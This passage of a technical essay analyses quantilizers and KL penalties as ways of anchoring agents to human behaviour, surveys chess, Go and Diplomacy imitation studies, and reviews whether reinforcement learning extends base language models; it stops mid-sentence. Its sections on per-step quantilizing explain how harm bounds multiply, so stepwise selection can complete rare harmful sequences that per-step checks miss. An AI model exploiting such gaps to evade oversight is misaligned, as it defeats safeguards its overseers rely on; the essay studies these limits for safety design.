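A KL-regularized agent can lose only a limited amount of reward by neglecting a rare action. One policy open to it is to take the best action, a*, every time. The KL divergence of that policy from the base distribution is −ln p(a*), which is the action's surprise, so J is r(a*) minus β times the surprise. The agent's actual policy has the highest J of all, so it does at least as well. Its expected reward can only be higher than its J, because the penalty it pays is never negative. It follows that

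r(a*) − Σ_a π*(a) r(a) ≤ β · (−ln p(a*))

If the model of human behaviour gives the best action a probability of 1 in 10,000, the shortfall is at most 9.2β. When the reward is the chance of winning a game and β is 0.01, anchoring the agent to the model lowers that chance by at most 9.2 percentage points, however good the rare move is.

The actual loss is usually smaller. When all the other actions are equally good, the loss peaks at about 6.4β, when the rare action is 7.4β better than the rest and the agent takes it only 14% of the time. There is less to lose if the rare action is less valuable, and the agent takes a more valuable one often enough to reduce the loss.

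The same argument works for any action b that the agent could fall back on. Its expected reward is at least r(b) minus β times the surprise of b, so its shortfall from the best action is at most

r(a*) − r(b) + β · (−ln p(b))

This is why an agent loses little by missing a rare action that is only slightly better than a common one. KataGo's developer thinks there were other moves about as good as move 37. If one of them were a quarter of a percentage point worse and had a prior of 30%, then with β again at 0.01, the limit on the agent's shortfall would drop from 9.2 points to about 1.5. About 1.2 of those points allow for the weaker moves that people make and the agent sometimes copies, and only the remaining quarter of a point is due to missing move 37.

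It also helps if several rare actions are equally good. Twenty such actions, each with a prior of 1 in 10,000, have a combined prior of 1 in 500, or a surprise of 6.2 nats, so the limit on the loss falls to 6.2β. But a 0.01-quantilizer faced with a single action that is this rare and very valuable loses 99% of that action's advantage over the second-best action, and that loss has no upper limit.

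### Five rare moves in one game

Suppose a win requires five particular moves, each with a prior of 1 in 10,000 in its position. An imitator makes all five with probability 10⁻²⁰, a surprise of 46 nats.

The quantilizer can be built to choose a plan for the whole game. With q = 0.01, the chance that its plan contains all five moves is at most 10⁻¹⁸. For the plan to be certain to contain them, q must be 10⁻²⁰, which gives a cost factor of 10²⁰. Best-of-n would need about 7 × 10¹⁹ sampled games for an even chance of finding all five.

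The other way is to quantilize each move separately. With q = 0.0001, the agent plays all five moves for certain, provided its score ranks the right move first each time. Nothing about the individual bounds looks alarming, but they multiply. Over T moves, the probability of any sequence can rise by a factor of up to 1/q at each move, so

π(sequence) ≤ p(sequence)/q^T

Quantilizing five moves gives a factor of 10²⁰, the same as for a whole-game quantilizer that is certain to play them. But the agent quantilizes its other moves too, and over 150 moves with q = 0.0001 the factor reaches 10⁶⁰⁰. Even q = 0.5, which only removes the worse half of the human distribution at each move, gives about 10⁴⁵.

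To keep the factor for a 150-move game at 100, the agent needs q = 0.97 at every move. It can then remove only the worst 3% of the distribution, which raises the probability of a 1-in-10,000 move to at most 1.03 in 10,000. This fits Taylor's finding, reported by MIRI, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The bounds don't multiply if each decision's hidden cost depends on that decision alone and earlier choices don't affect later situations. The expected costs then add up, and the factor stays at 1/q. The danger is harm that requires a combination of unusual steps. If people would take each of five such steps one time in 10,000, they would almost never complete the series, but an agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.0001 might complete it every time.

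A KL penalty, by contrast, leads to the same policy whether it applies to each move or to the whole game, as long as the agent plans ahead properly. This is because the penalties for successive moves add up to the penalty for the game. The agent has an even chance of playing the five moves if they are worth 46β more than everything else, and its shortfall is at most 46β. This limit still holds when β = 0.01, but at 46 percentage points it is no longer reassuring.

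To plan ahead properly, an anchored agent must count the penalties on its future moves. The first of the five moves is worth playing only if the other four are likely to follow. If the agent takes its estimates from an unrestricted program such as AlphaZero, it will overrate the first move, because those estimates are based on a continuation it will probably not play. In the AlphaZero line that leads to a queen sacrifice, for example, an anchored agent could easily play the preparatory bishop move and then never make the sacrifice.

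All these figures assume that the five moves are the only way to win. If an imitator would win one game in a hundred by any route, the best 1% of its games are all wins. A 0.01-quantilizer that could tell in advance which complete plans succeed would then win every time without playing any of the five.

### Likely steps to an unlikely result

The same multiplication applies to stepwise searches like FunSearch. In the earlier example, a program needs five edits, each with a 1 in 100 chance, so the chance of getting all five at once is 10⁻¹⁰. If the search draws 500 complete programs from the original prompt, its chance of success is 1 in 20 million. If it instead draws five rounds of 100 and keeps the best program after each round, it has a 63% chance of finding each edit and about a 10% chance of finding all five, assuming that each edit raises the score.

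In this example, selecting in rounds makes the final program about a billion times as likely as it was under the language model. The bound for five rounds of best-of-100 is 100⁵, or 10 billion, compared with 500 for a single round of 500 samples. Stepwise search saves computation but doesn't tighten the cost bound. If it runs until it succeeds, the finished program's probability rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to nearly 1, and a hidden flaw unique to that program is as likely to end up in the result as if an optimizer had written the program directly.

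Checking that each edit looks like something a person might write therefore doesn't limit how far the whole search departs from the base distribution. Designers would have to set a limit for the whole search. A total factor of 100 over five rounds allows only best-of-2 in each round, which reduces the chance of finding all five edits to about 1 in 320 million. The bound describes the worst case. A program that improves a cap set is easy to test and probably does little hidden harm, while a plan that affects many people may do harm that no test reveals.

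Training can produce the same effect gradually. In the discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another commenter proposes repeatedly training a model on its own outputs to improve its idea of good work. In an idealized version, each round keeps the best-scoring 5% of outputs and the next model reproduces them exactly, which makes it a 0.05-quantilizer of the model before it. The chance of the rare action rises from 0.01% to 0.2%, then 4%, then 80%, and after a fourth round it is certain. Each model can make an output at most 20 times as likely as the previous model did, but after four rounds the limit relative to the original human data is 160,000 times. The author replied that a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

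### A puzzle the imitator can't solve

An action can also look rare because the model of human behaviour is poor. In Taylor's example, a person routinely solves a Sudoku that an AI can solve only by its own methods, not the way a person would. If the AI learns to imitate how people fill in the grid, its imitation will usually contain mistakes, and an agent anchored to that imitation will have trouble solving the puzzle.

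Suppose the puzzle has 50 empty cells and the imitator gets each one right with a probability of 80%. It then completes the grid correctly about one time in 70,000. A 0.01-quantilizer of this imitator solves the puzzle at most one time in 700. A KL-regularized agent that receives a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise solves it about half the time at β = 0.09 and almost every time at β = 0.05.

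Taylor worries that this second agent may not solve the puzzle as a human would, because a KL penalty lets it make some ways of filling in the grid far more likely than the imitator does. This hardly matters for an ordinary Sudoku, which has only one correct grid, but it does matter for tasks with many solutions that earn full reward, some of which people would never use or accept.

The quantilizer's bound on expected harm is also less useful than it seems in such a case, because it compares the agent with the imitator rather than with the people the imitator learned from. An imitator that can't follow human reasoning in a puzzle may make harmful mistakes elsewhere that people would avoid, and the bound allows a 0.01-quantilizer to cause up to 100 times the expected harm of those mistakes.

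A more accurate imitation model would remove the loss in the Sudoku case because it would solve the puzzle about as often as people do.

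## How strong agents tied to human play have proved to be

The formulas so far put an upper limit on how much an anchored agent can lose. Its actual loss depends on how good the moves people favour are and how well the agent can identify the best of them. Researchers have tested this mostly in games, with agents ranging from pure imitators to search programs that are penalised only slightly for departing from human play.

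### Imitators that outplay their models

The original Maia is a set of nine chess networks. Each learned from about 10 million games between players in one 100-point rating band on Lichess, a free online chess site. The lowest band starts at 1100 and the highest at 1900. The networks play without search.

The lowest network learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 but plays better than they do, consistently reaching about 1500, Zhang and Malach (2024) report in a blog post titled *Transcendence*. Jacob and colleagues judge from the highest network's public results that it plays worse than the people it copies, clearly below 1950, the middle of its band, except in bullet games, where players have little time to think. The networks improve much less from one band to the next than the players do. In Go, models trained to imitate games between masters had reached only a mid-level expert standard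 on online servers when Jacob and colleagues reviewed them.

The blog post summarizes an experiment on the first of these effects. In the full paper, *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained versions of a network called ChessFormer on Lichess games from 2023, leaving out all players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500. ChessFormer processes each game as text, without being given the board or the rules, and forfeits if it fails to produce a legal move in five attempts. To rate each version, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three weak settings of Stockfish, an open-source engine that is superhuman at full strength.

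The versions limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, far above anyone in their training data, but only at a low sampling temperature. As in AlphaGo Zero's training games, at a temperature τ of 1 the program samples moves from the model's unaltered probabilities, and near zero it almost always plays the model's first choice.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

A short argument shows why the temperature matters. Suppose k players are equally likely to have made the move in any recorded position, and player i chooses move a with probability fᵢ(a). A perfect imitator then has the policy

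f(a) = (1/k) · Σᵢ fᵢ(a)

If the imitator samples from this policy, its expected reward in each position is the average of the players' expected rewards. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the imitator can't do better than the best player in that position.

Lowering the temperature can make an imitator play better than the people it imitates. For example, two players might each find the only good move in a position 40% of the time, with one otherwise always making blunder A and the other blunder B. At τ = 1, an imitator of both plays the good move 40% of the time and each blunder 30%, so it does no better than either player. At τ = 0.5 it plays the good move 47% of the time, and near zero it plays it almost always, although each player blunders 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote, which helps when players make different mistakes.

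To find where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took the games that the 1000-limit version played at τ = 0.001 and drew 100 alternatives at τ = 1 for each of its moves. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. Much of the gain came from a few positions, some with gains of more than five percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players play sensibly until they make a serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

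The version limited to 1500 gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were less diverse, and in common positions the recorded moves did vary less as the limit rose. Their measure covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, so it includes little of the middle game, where many of the blunders presumably occur. The results also fit another explanation, that all three versions ended up near 1500 because a network of this size can't do much better when it isn't given the board position.

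As in AlphaGo's search, a temperature below 1 makes rare moves even rarer. An imitator that gains strength this way becomes less likely to make discoveries like move 37. Zhang and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond human experts.

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, models people as answering questions with some error and an imitator as learning to predict their answers. This kind of averaging removes what he calls noise. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people share a bias of 5 and that each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. Their average squared error is 25 + 100 = 125, while the squared error of their average answer is about 25 + 1 = 26. Averaging nearly eliminates the individual errors but leaves the full bias. Professionals shared a low opinion of the fifth-line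 shoulder hit, so a vote among them would have rejected the move.

His second mechanism is specialization. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the likely answer to each question gives a hydrologist's answer about water and an entomologist's about insects. It can beat every individual overall while giving only answers that some person would give. The argument about averages assumed that every player is equally likely to appear in every position. If players instead reach the positions they understand more often, even an imitator at τ = 1 might beat the best of them.

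Cunningham's other three mechanisms could lead to answers that nobody would have given:

- An imitator may interpolate between people who know different things and answer a question that falls between their fields.
- It may have better priors, in the sense of better assumptions about what patterns to expect. A model trained on old astronomical records might predict a planet's position from a cycle that no astronomer had noticed.
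- It may contain tacit knowledge, which people use in judging examples but can't state or apply directly. A program could then search for the output that the learned judgement rates highest.

Cunningham distinguishes four standards of superhuman performance. An imitator may have a smaller error than the average person, the group's averaged answer, the best individual, or whoever does best on each separate question. It can meet the first three through noise reduction and specialization, and ChessFormer met the third, as measured by rating. To beat the fourth outright, an imitator must give answers that nobody in the group gave. Cunningham found no clear case of a language model doing this through interpolation or better priors. His best evidence for tacit knowledge is a model trained on people's ratings of summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, but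 it was no longer a pure imitator, because its developers had optimized it against the ratings.

### Adding search to a human model

A vote among players doesn't help when the right move takes calculation that few of them do. Jacob and colleagues added some of that calculation by running 50-simulation searches on top of human-imitation models. They used Maia for chess and a Go network trained on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014. For each exploration constant, the table gives the share of human moves predicted and the score in about 1,000 games against the same network without search. A higher constant keeps the search closer to human play. The chess figures are for the Maia network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999.

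| Constant | Chess moves predicted | Chess score | Go moves predicted | Go score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

When the constant is 1 or higher, search makes the agent both stronger and better at predicting people. A score of 92.2% corresponds to an advantage of about 430 Elo points. The extra strength comes with less human-like play only at 0.5, where accuracy falls by less than one percentage point.

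Some of the gain at the tightest settings comes from avoiding unlikely blunders, as in ChessFormer. When both sides sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which already removes many blunders, the chess score at a constant of 10 fell from 72.2% to 62.4%. The score at a constant of 1 hardly changed, so the search must improve play there in some way that a vote doesn't.

Search seems to contribute planning that imitation alone lacks. In chess, it improved predictions of human moves most for strong players and slow games. For players rated 1900 to 1999, the best setting added 0.8 percentage points of accuracy in three-minute games and 2.2 in games with 15 minutes a side and 15 extra seconds a move. This helps to explain why the highest-level Maia network is weaker than the players it imitates, since it copies moves they chose after thinking ahead but doesn't think ahead itself. Jacob's group estimated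 that it was hundreds of Elo points weaker and expected search to make up the difference, though they didn't test the result against people.

The tie to human play in these experiments differs from the KL penalty analysed earlier in a way that matters for rare moves. Tree search approximately maximizes

Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − λ · Σ_a p(a) ln(p(a)/π(a)), with λ ≈ c/√N

where c is the constant, N the number of simulations and Q(a) the estimated value of a move. The two policies have changed places inside the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimum

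π(a) = λ · p(a) / (α − Q(a))

with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. If all the other moves are equally good, a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 reaches an even chance when its value is higher by about 2λ. A move with a prior of one in a million needs almost exactly the same lead. Under the earlier penalty, the required lead grew with the move's surprise, from 9.2β to 13.8β.

Tree search is in principle much more tolerant of rare moves, but the formula assumes that the search has already estimated the value of every move. A search of 50 simulations will almost never try a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000. The playing strength shown in the table comes from choosing better among moves that people do consider.

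### Allie and the best human players

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* presents Allie, a chess program with a similar design that played against people. Allie's network has 355 million parameters and learned from human play alone, using 91 million Lichess blitz games. It predicts the next move, how long a person would spend on it, and the result of the game.

Allie's developers compared four versions of it. The first samples moves from the imitation model at the opponent's rating, and the second always plays the model's first choice for a 2500-rated player. The third adds a search of 50 simulations to every move. The fourth also averages 50 simulations per move but uses more where people would think longer. Without search, Allie predicts 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for a combination of Maia networks that always uses the one closest to the player's rating.

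The study covered 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The version with adaptive search came within 49 Elo points, on average, of the strength of opponents rated from 1000 to 2600. It was nearly even with those at 2500, where the versions without search and the version with a fixed 50 simulations did substantially worse. An agent that learned everything from people, most of them much weaker, can therefore play about evenly with very strong amateurs and professionals in fast games. A rating of 2500 is at the 99.6th percentile on Lichess, so the paper's term "grandmaster-level" may overstate the agent's strength. The developers wanted even games, so this result is a lower limit on how strong such an agent could be.

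Above that level, even predicting human moves becomes difficult. In the preprint *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) used the newer Maia-3 to propose 16 moves in each position, Stockfish to evaluate them, and a small trained network to adjust their probabilities. In blitz games by people rated above 3000, this raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 60.1% to 66.1%. The improvement was greatest where Maia-3's first choice loses to a tactic and the player avoids it, which again suggests that the imitation model did not capture some of the players' calculation.

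Carlson also found that between 76% and 98% of the data rated above 3000 came from accounts run by engines or flagged for breaking the site's rules, and he removed those accounts. A base distribution built from the highest-rated games without this check would anchor the agent largely to machine play.

In the cleaned data, 99.7% of the moves by players rated above 3000 were among Maia-3's 16 candidates. At 40 moves a game, such a player would make a move outside the list about once every eight games. Carlson's prediction tests don't show whether the candidates also include the moves that a full-strength engine would choose.

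### Where human conventions are worth points

In chess and Go, two players have opposite interests, so an ideal strategy guarantees a certain result against any opponent, whether or not the opponent shares the agent's habits. When chance early in training led two AlphaZero networks to the Berlin Defence and two to the traditional move, neither pair was at a disadvantage.

In games that require cooperation, an arbitrary choice can make an agent a poor partner for people. Suppose two players each choose A or B and score a point only if they match, and 90% of people choose A. Agents trained against copies of themselves may settle on either letter. Both score perfectly in self-play, but with a human partner an agent that chose A averages 0.9 and one that chose B averages 0.1. Further self-play won't reveal the mistake. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way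 stop, which has to follow the local custom even if another rule would work just as well.

Their main test case was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. A player needs 18 of the 34 supply centres to win. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Winning without help is difficult. In the no-press version the researchers used, players can't send messages, so they have to infer each other's intentions from the moves.

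Self-play agents predict human behaviour poorly in Diplomacy. Jacob's group found that an agent trained by self-play without human games predicted only 29.1% of human orders, and one that started from a human model predicted 37.8%. They also cite earlier work in which further reinforcement learning made a human-trained network stop cooperating. Such an agent and a human ally can misread each other's moves. By contrast, an earlier program that searched among actions proposed by a human-imitation model had reached human-level results in no-press Diplomacy.

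Jacob's group then added an explicit penalty for leaving human play, in a method called piKL-Hedge. In each turn the program works as follows:

1. An imitation model proposes up to 30 likely actions for every player, where an action is a complete set of orders.
2. The program simulates the turn 512 times. Each time, it samples an action for every player and uses a value network, trained on human games, to estimate how well each of a player's candidates would have done against the others' choices.
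3. After each simulation it updates every player's policy. With many simulations the policy approaches p(a) · exp(v(a)/λ), rescaled to sum to one, where v(a) is the candidate's average value so far.
4. It plays from the average of its policies over all the simulations.

The third step has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with λ in place of β. But here v(a) depends on what the other players do, and the program models them as staying close to human play too. The penalty therefore keeps the agent close to human play and also improves its predictions of the other players.

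With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as well as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that model. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than versions without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. In games with seven players drawn from a pool of eight programs, it averaged 32.9% of the points, compared with 31.3% for a version without a penalty and 7.9% for the imitation model.

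The lead of 1.6 points over the version without a penalty is small and could be chance, since each average has a standard error of 0.7 points. A light penalty evidently did no harm and may have helped a little. Much of that help presumably came from the choice of opponents, since all the players in these experiments were programs and most of those in the pool had learned from human games.

A λ of 0.001 is also a very weak anchor. On a scale where the whole score is 1, an action with a prior of 1 in 10,000 needs an advantage of only 0.0092 over equally good alternatives to be chosen half the time, compared with 0.92 at λ = 0.1. In practice, most of the restriction comes from the list of 30 candidates, because the agent can't choose an action outside it at any λ. The versions without a penalty used the same kind of list. The experiments therefore compare two ways of choosing among likely human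 actions, and don't test what an agent could gain from unlikely ones.

In two-player games with opposite interests, if both players use the method, neither policy can be exploited by more than λ times the surprise of the least likely action. This bound is close to the earlier limit on how much a KL penalty can reduce performance. It doesn't apply to seven-player games, so the benefit of human conventions there has to be shown by experiments.

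### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

The gap between the best human play and the best machine play gives a sense of how much strength an agent could lose by being anchored to human play. In Go, a match in July 2026 gave a rough measure of this gap. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts the advantage at roughly 18 points.

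Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1. He resigned the first game after a mistake in a corner, though his chance of winning had been above 99%, and won the second by 4.5 points, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he won the third by 11.5 points and that his chance of winning never fell below 95%.

This result was better than most people expected. Shin had put his chance at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). In an interview with Lantz, who writes the blog Donkeyspace, the Go teacher Nate Morse said FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals at the same handicap. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time.

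The conditions favoured Shin. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Professionals who play FineArt get about a minute a move. Morse says the organizers had also toned down the features that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. Three games is a small sample, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. He considered an even game impossible to win.

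The best human player is probably about two stones weaker than KataGo under these conditions, and further behind if KataGo uses its full resources. Chosun Online also reports an estimate that the AlphaGo of 2016 would need three stones to be level with today's KataGo. If both figures are about right, Shin may now be stronger than the program that beat Lee Sedol. An agent that imitates today's best players would then have much stronger play to copy than one built in 2016, partly because those players have spent a decade learning from unanchored programs. In the second game, Shin played more than 50 moves without a mistake, following an opening sequence that became popular after AlphaGo.

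The third game also shows how little may separate the two sides on a typical move. Shin began about 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, losing 7 points over his roughly 110 moves, or about 0.06 points a move. KataGo's developer has likewise described programs as winning through many slight improvements. Morse thinks Shin calculated at least as well as KataGo but was worse at judging which of several acceptable results was best. An anchored agent could recover that kind of loss if the better moves are among those that people consider, but the match doesn't show how often they are.

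KataGo's approach had a weakness in a handicap game. Shin remarked, "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks." A player who starts far behind needs the opponent to make mistakes, and a model of human play would help it find positions where people are likely to make them. Knowing what people do can therefore help an agent gain points even in a purely competitive game, although the agent can predict its opponent this way without being tied to human moves itself.

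### Which agents faced an unanchored rival

To measure how much an anchor to human play weakens an agent, researchers would need to compare an anchored agent with an unanchored one that has the same evaluations and the same amount of computation. The table shows how close each experiment came to this comparison.

| Agent | What evaluates its moves | Opponents in the strength test | Free rival with equal computation |
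|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | Nothing beyond the imitation model | Players on Lichess | No |
| ChessFormer | Nothing beyond the imitation model | Weak settings of Stockfish | No |
| Search on Maia and a Go imitator | Value networks trained on human games | The same networks without search | No |
| Allie | A value network trained on human games | Players on Lichess | No |
| piKL-Hedge | A value network trained on human games | Other Diplomacy programs | Only among 30 human-like candidates |

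Diplomacy comes closest to a direct comparison between agents tied to human play and free ones, but even its "free" agents could choose only from moves that an imitation model proposed. In chess and Go, Jacob's group varied the constant that sets how closely an agent is tied to human play, while keeping the search at 50 simulations. Each setting played only against the imitation model, so the tightly and loosely tied agents never played each other.

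A more basic problem, shown in the second column, is that every agent in the table that searches also learned from people how to judge positions. If such an agent is weaker than KataGo or Stockfish, the reason may be the restriction on its moves or the quality of its judgement, and these experiments can't separate the two. The comparison between AlphaGo Zero and a human-trained network had the same problem.

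KataGo already has most of the features needed for a cleaner test. As Carlson notes, it can blend its human-imitation network into its own search. A researcher could keep KataGo's evaluations and the number of simulations fixed, increase the human network's influence in steps, and have each version play the unrestricted program. Recording the probability the human network gives to each move on which the versions disagree would show how much of the lost strength comes from giving up moves rated at 1 in 10,000 and how much from giving up moves rated at 1 in 20. None of these studies measured this.

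## Whether reinforcement learning takes language models beyond what their base models can produce

Researchers have not yet compared an anchored chess or Go program with a free one that is otherwise identical. Language models come closer to allowing that comparison because developers first train a model to imitate human text and then train the same model to give correct answers. If the second stage only makes some of the first model's answers more frequent, the resulting model stays close to human behaviour much as an anchored agent does, although nobody designed it to.

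### From imitating writers to getting answers right

A base model is a language model that has been trained on text but has not yet had any reinforcement learning. It learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one), as AlphaGo's imitation network learned to predict the next move, so it is a human-imitation model whose actions are tokens. It imitates what people write down, which is only part of what they do. A published proof, for example, leaves out the failed attempts. Recent training text probably also contains a fair amount written by other models.

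Most research on the second stage concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answer. The model writes several responses to a problem, and each earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In GRPO, a widely used version of the method, the program then computes an advantage for each response i,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

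and changes the weights to raise or lower the response's log probability in proportion to its advantage. If one of eight responses is right, its advantage is +2.65 and that of each wrong one is −0.38.

Like AlphaGo Zero, the model learns from its own attempts. But AlphaGo Zero started with nearly equal probabilities for a few hundred moves, whereas a base model has an enormous number of possible continuations and gives some of them much higher probabilities than others. Without those differences in probability, it would almost never write a correct solution to learn from. They may also keep it from producing anything people wouldn't write.

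### What a base model solves in hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities that its base model lacks. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The usual test score can't settle the question because it measures how often a single response is right. A base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts almost always fails at k = 1 but usually succeeds at k = 1,024.

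The mathematics experiments compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B, with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition questions from 2024. In the experiments on programming and on problems with pictures, the starting models had already had some fine-tuning. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

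The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME24, one trained model was nearly 30 points ahead of its base model at k = 1 but fell behind at larger k.

Yue's group also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, which is easier.

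| Training steps | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved almost three times as many new Omni-MATH problems on the first try as the base model did. But when both had 256 tries at each problem, it failed on about 43 more problems than the base model.

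The loss is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and on MATH500 all six beat the base model at k = 256, by one to six problems out of 500. Three were also very slightly ahead on the unseen Omni-MATH problems. The clearest losses came with longer training.

The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. On AIME24, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. (If each of the four differences had been equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same model by chance one time in eight.) The trained model solved 20 of about 50 programming problems, and the base model solved all but one of those 20.

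To test whether the reasoning was new, they took two AIME24 problems, sampled 16 responses to each from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and measured the responses' perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprise per token. The perplexities fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so the trained model's responses were typical of what the base model writes.

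This is good evidence that training hadn't produced a foreign style of reasoning, but weak evidence about rare ideas. A single token with a surprise of 9.2 nats in a 1,000-token answer adds 0.0092 to the average and raises the perplexity by less than 1%. One unusual step is therefore hard to detect in the average, as move 37 would be in the total for a whole game.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate reasoning that a stronger model wrote, gave a different result. DeepSeek had trained a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the output of its much larger model R1, and that version stayed well above its base model at every k. R1 had been through reinforcement learning on top of its own base model, so the comparison doesn't show whether R1's reasoning went beyond what that base model could produce.

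### How rare a solution the tests could detect

A base model given 1,024 attempts at a problem has a 64% chance of solving it at least once if each attempt succeeds one time in 1,000, but only a 10% chance if each succeeds one time in 10,000. The tests can therefore show that a solution had a surprise of up to about 7 nats under the base model, but they provide little evidence about solutions as improbable as move 37.

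In the run in the table, each training step used 128 problems with eight responses to each, so 450 steps produced about 230 responses for each of the 2,000 training problems. If the probabilities had stayed at the base model's values, a solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have had a 2.3% chance of appearing even once in those 230 responses. A model that learns from about 230 attempts at each problem could hardly be expected to find much that the base model misses in 256. Yue and colleagues also tried 32 responses per problem instead of eight. Coverage improved slightly, but the base model's was still higher, and they left open whether much more training would reverse the result.

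### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. A high pass@k could therefore reflect luck, which would raise the base model's score most because its answers are more varied.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. On AIME24, after they removed questions that the model could guess, the base model had sound solutions to five of six problems (leaving aside one unclear case) and the trained model to four of six. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a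 program has to pass a whole set of tests.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, drew the opposite conclusion from a larger check. They counted a response as a success only if the answer was correct and the reasoning was correct and complete. There were too many responses to read by hand, so they used a smaller reasoning model from DeepSeek as the judge and checked its reliability on a sample. They then compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up at a moderately large number of attempts per problem when only the answer had to be right, but when the reasoning had to be right too, the trained model stayed ahead at every number they tested, up to 1,024.

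They also give an argument for why rewarding only answers should improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and a share s of responses has sound reasoning. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected advantages in a large group are

sound: (1 − s)(α − β)/σ

unsound: −s(α − β)/σ

The first is positive and the second negative. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and s = 0.1, they are 1.87 and −0.21, so training strongly reinforces sound reasoning even though only a tenth of responses contain it.

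The theorem assumes that sound responses already appear in the sample. It explains how training makes existing good reasoning more common, which Yue's group don't dispute. It doesn't settle whether training can produce reasoning that the base model almost never produces.

The measurements conflict, perhaps partly because they differ in what they count as a complete solution. A base model that has the right idea but skips steps fails the stricter test, and training on checked answers may well teach a model to write out its steps. The case that Yue's group left aside was unclear because of skipped steps. An automatic judge that learned from a reasoning model could also favour that model's style. But Yue's group checked only a few dozen problems by hand, most of them easy by current standards.

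Other researchers replied by changing the training or the test. As Wen and colleagues summarize these replies, the group behind ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training, saw new reasoning patterns but also some loss of coverage. That group suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped too soon. Another group found gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024, with a lasting lead over the base model on recent programming problems that a model is unlikely to solve by guessing. A third group saw the same pattern as Yue's group on mathematics but a different one on complex puzzles. Together, these results make it doubtful that training never extends what a model can solve, though several of the groups still found a loss of variety.

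### Solutions that never appear in training

This kind of training is on-policy, which means that the model learns only from responses it currently produces. For a simplified picture, suppose every possible answer y has its own adjustable score and the scores determine the probabilities. The average push that training gives to the score of y is then

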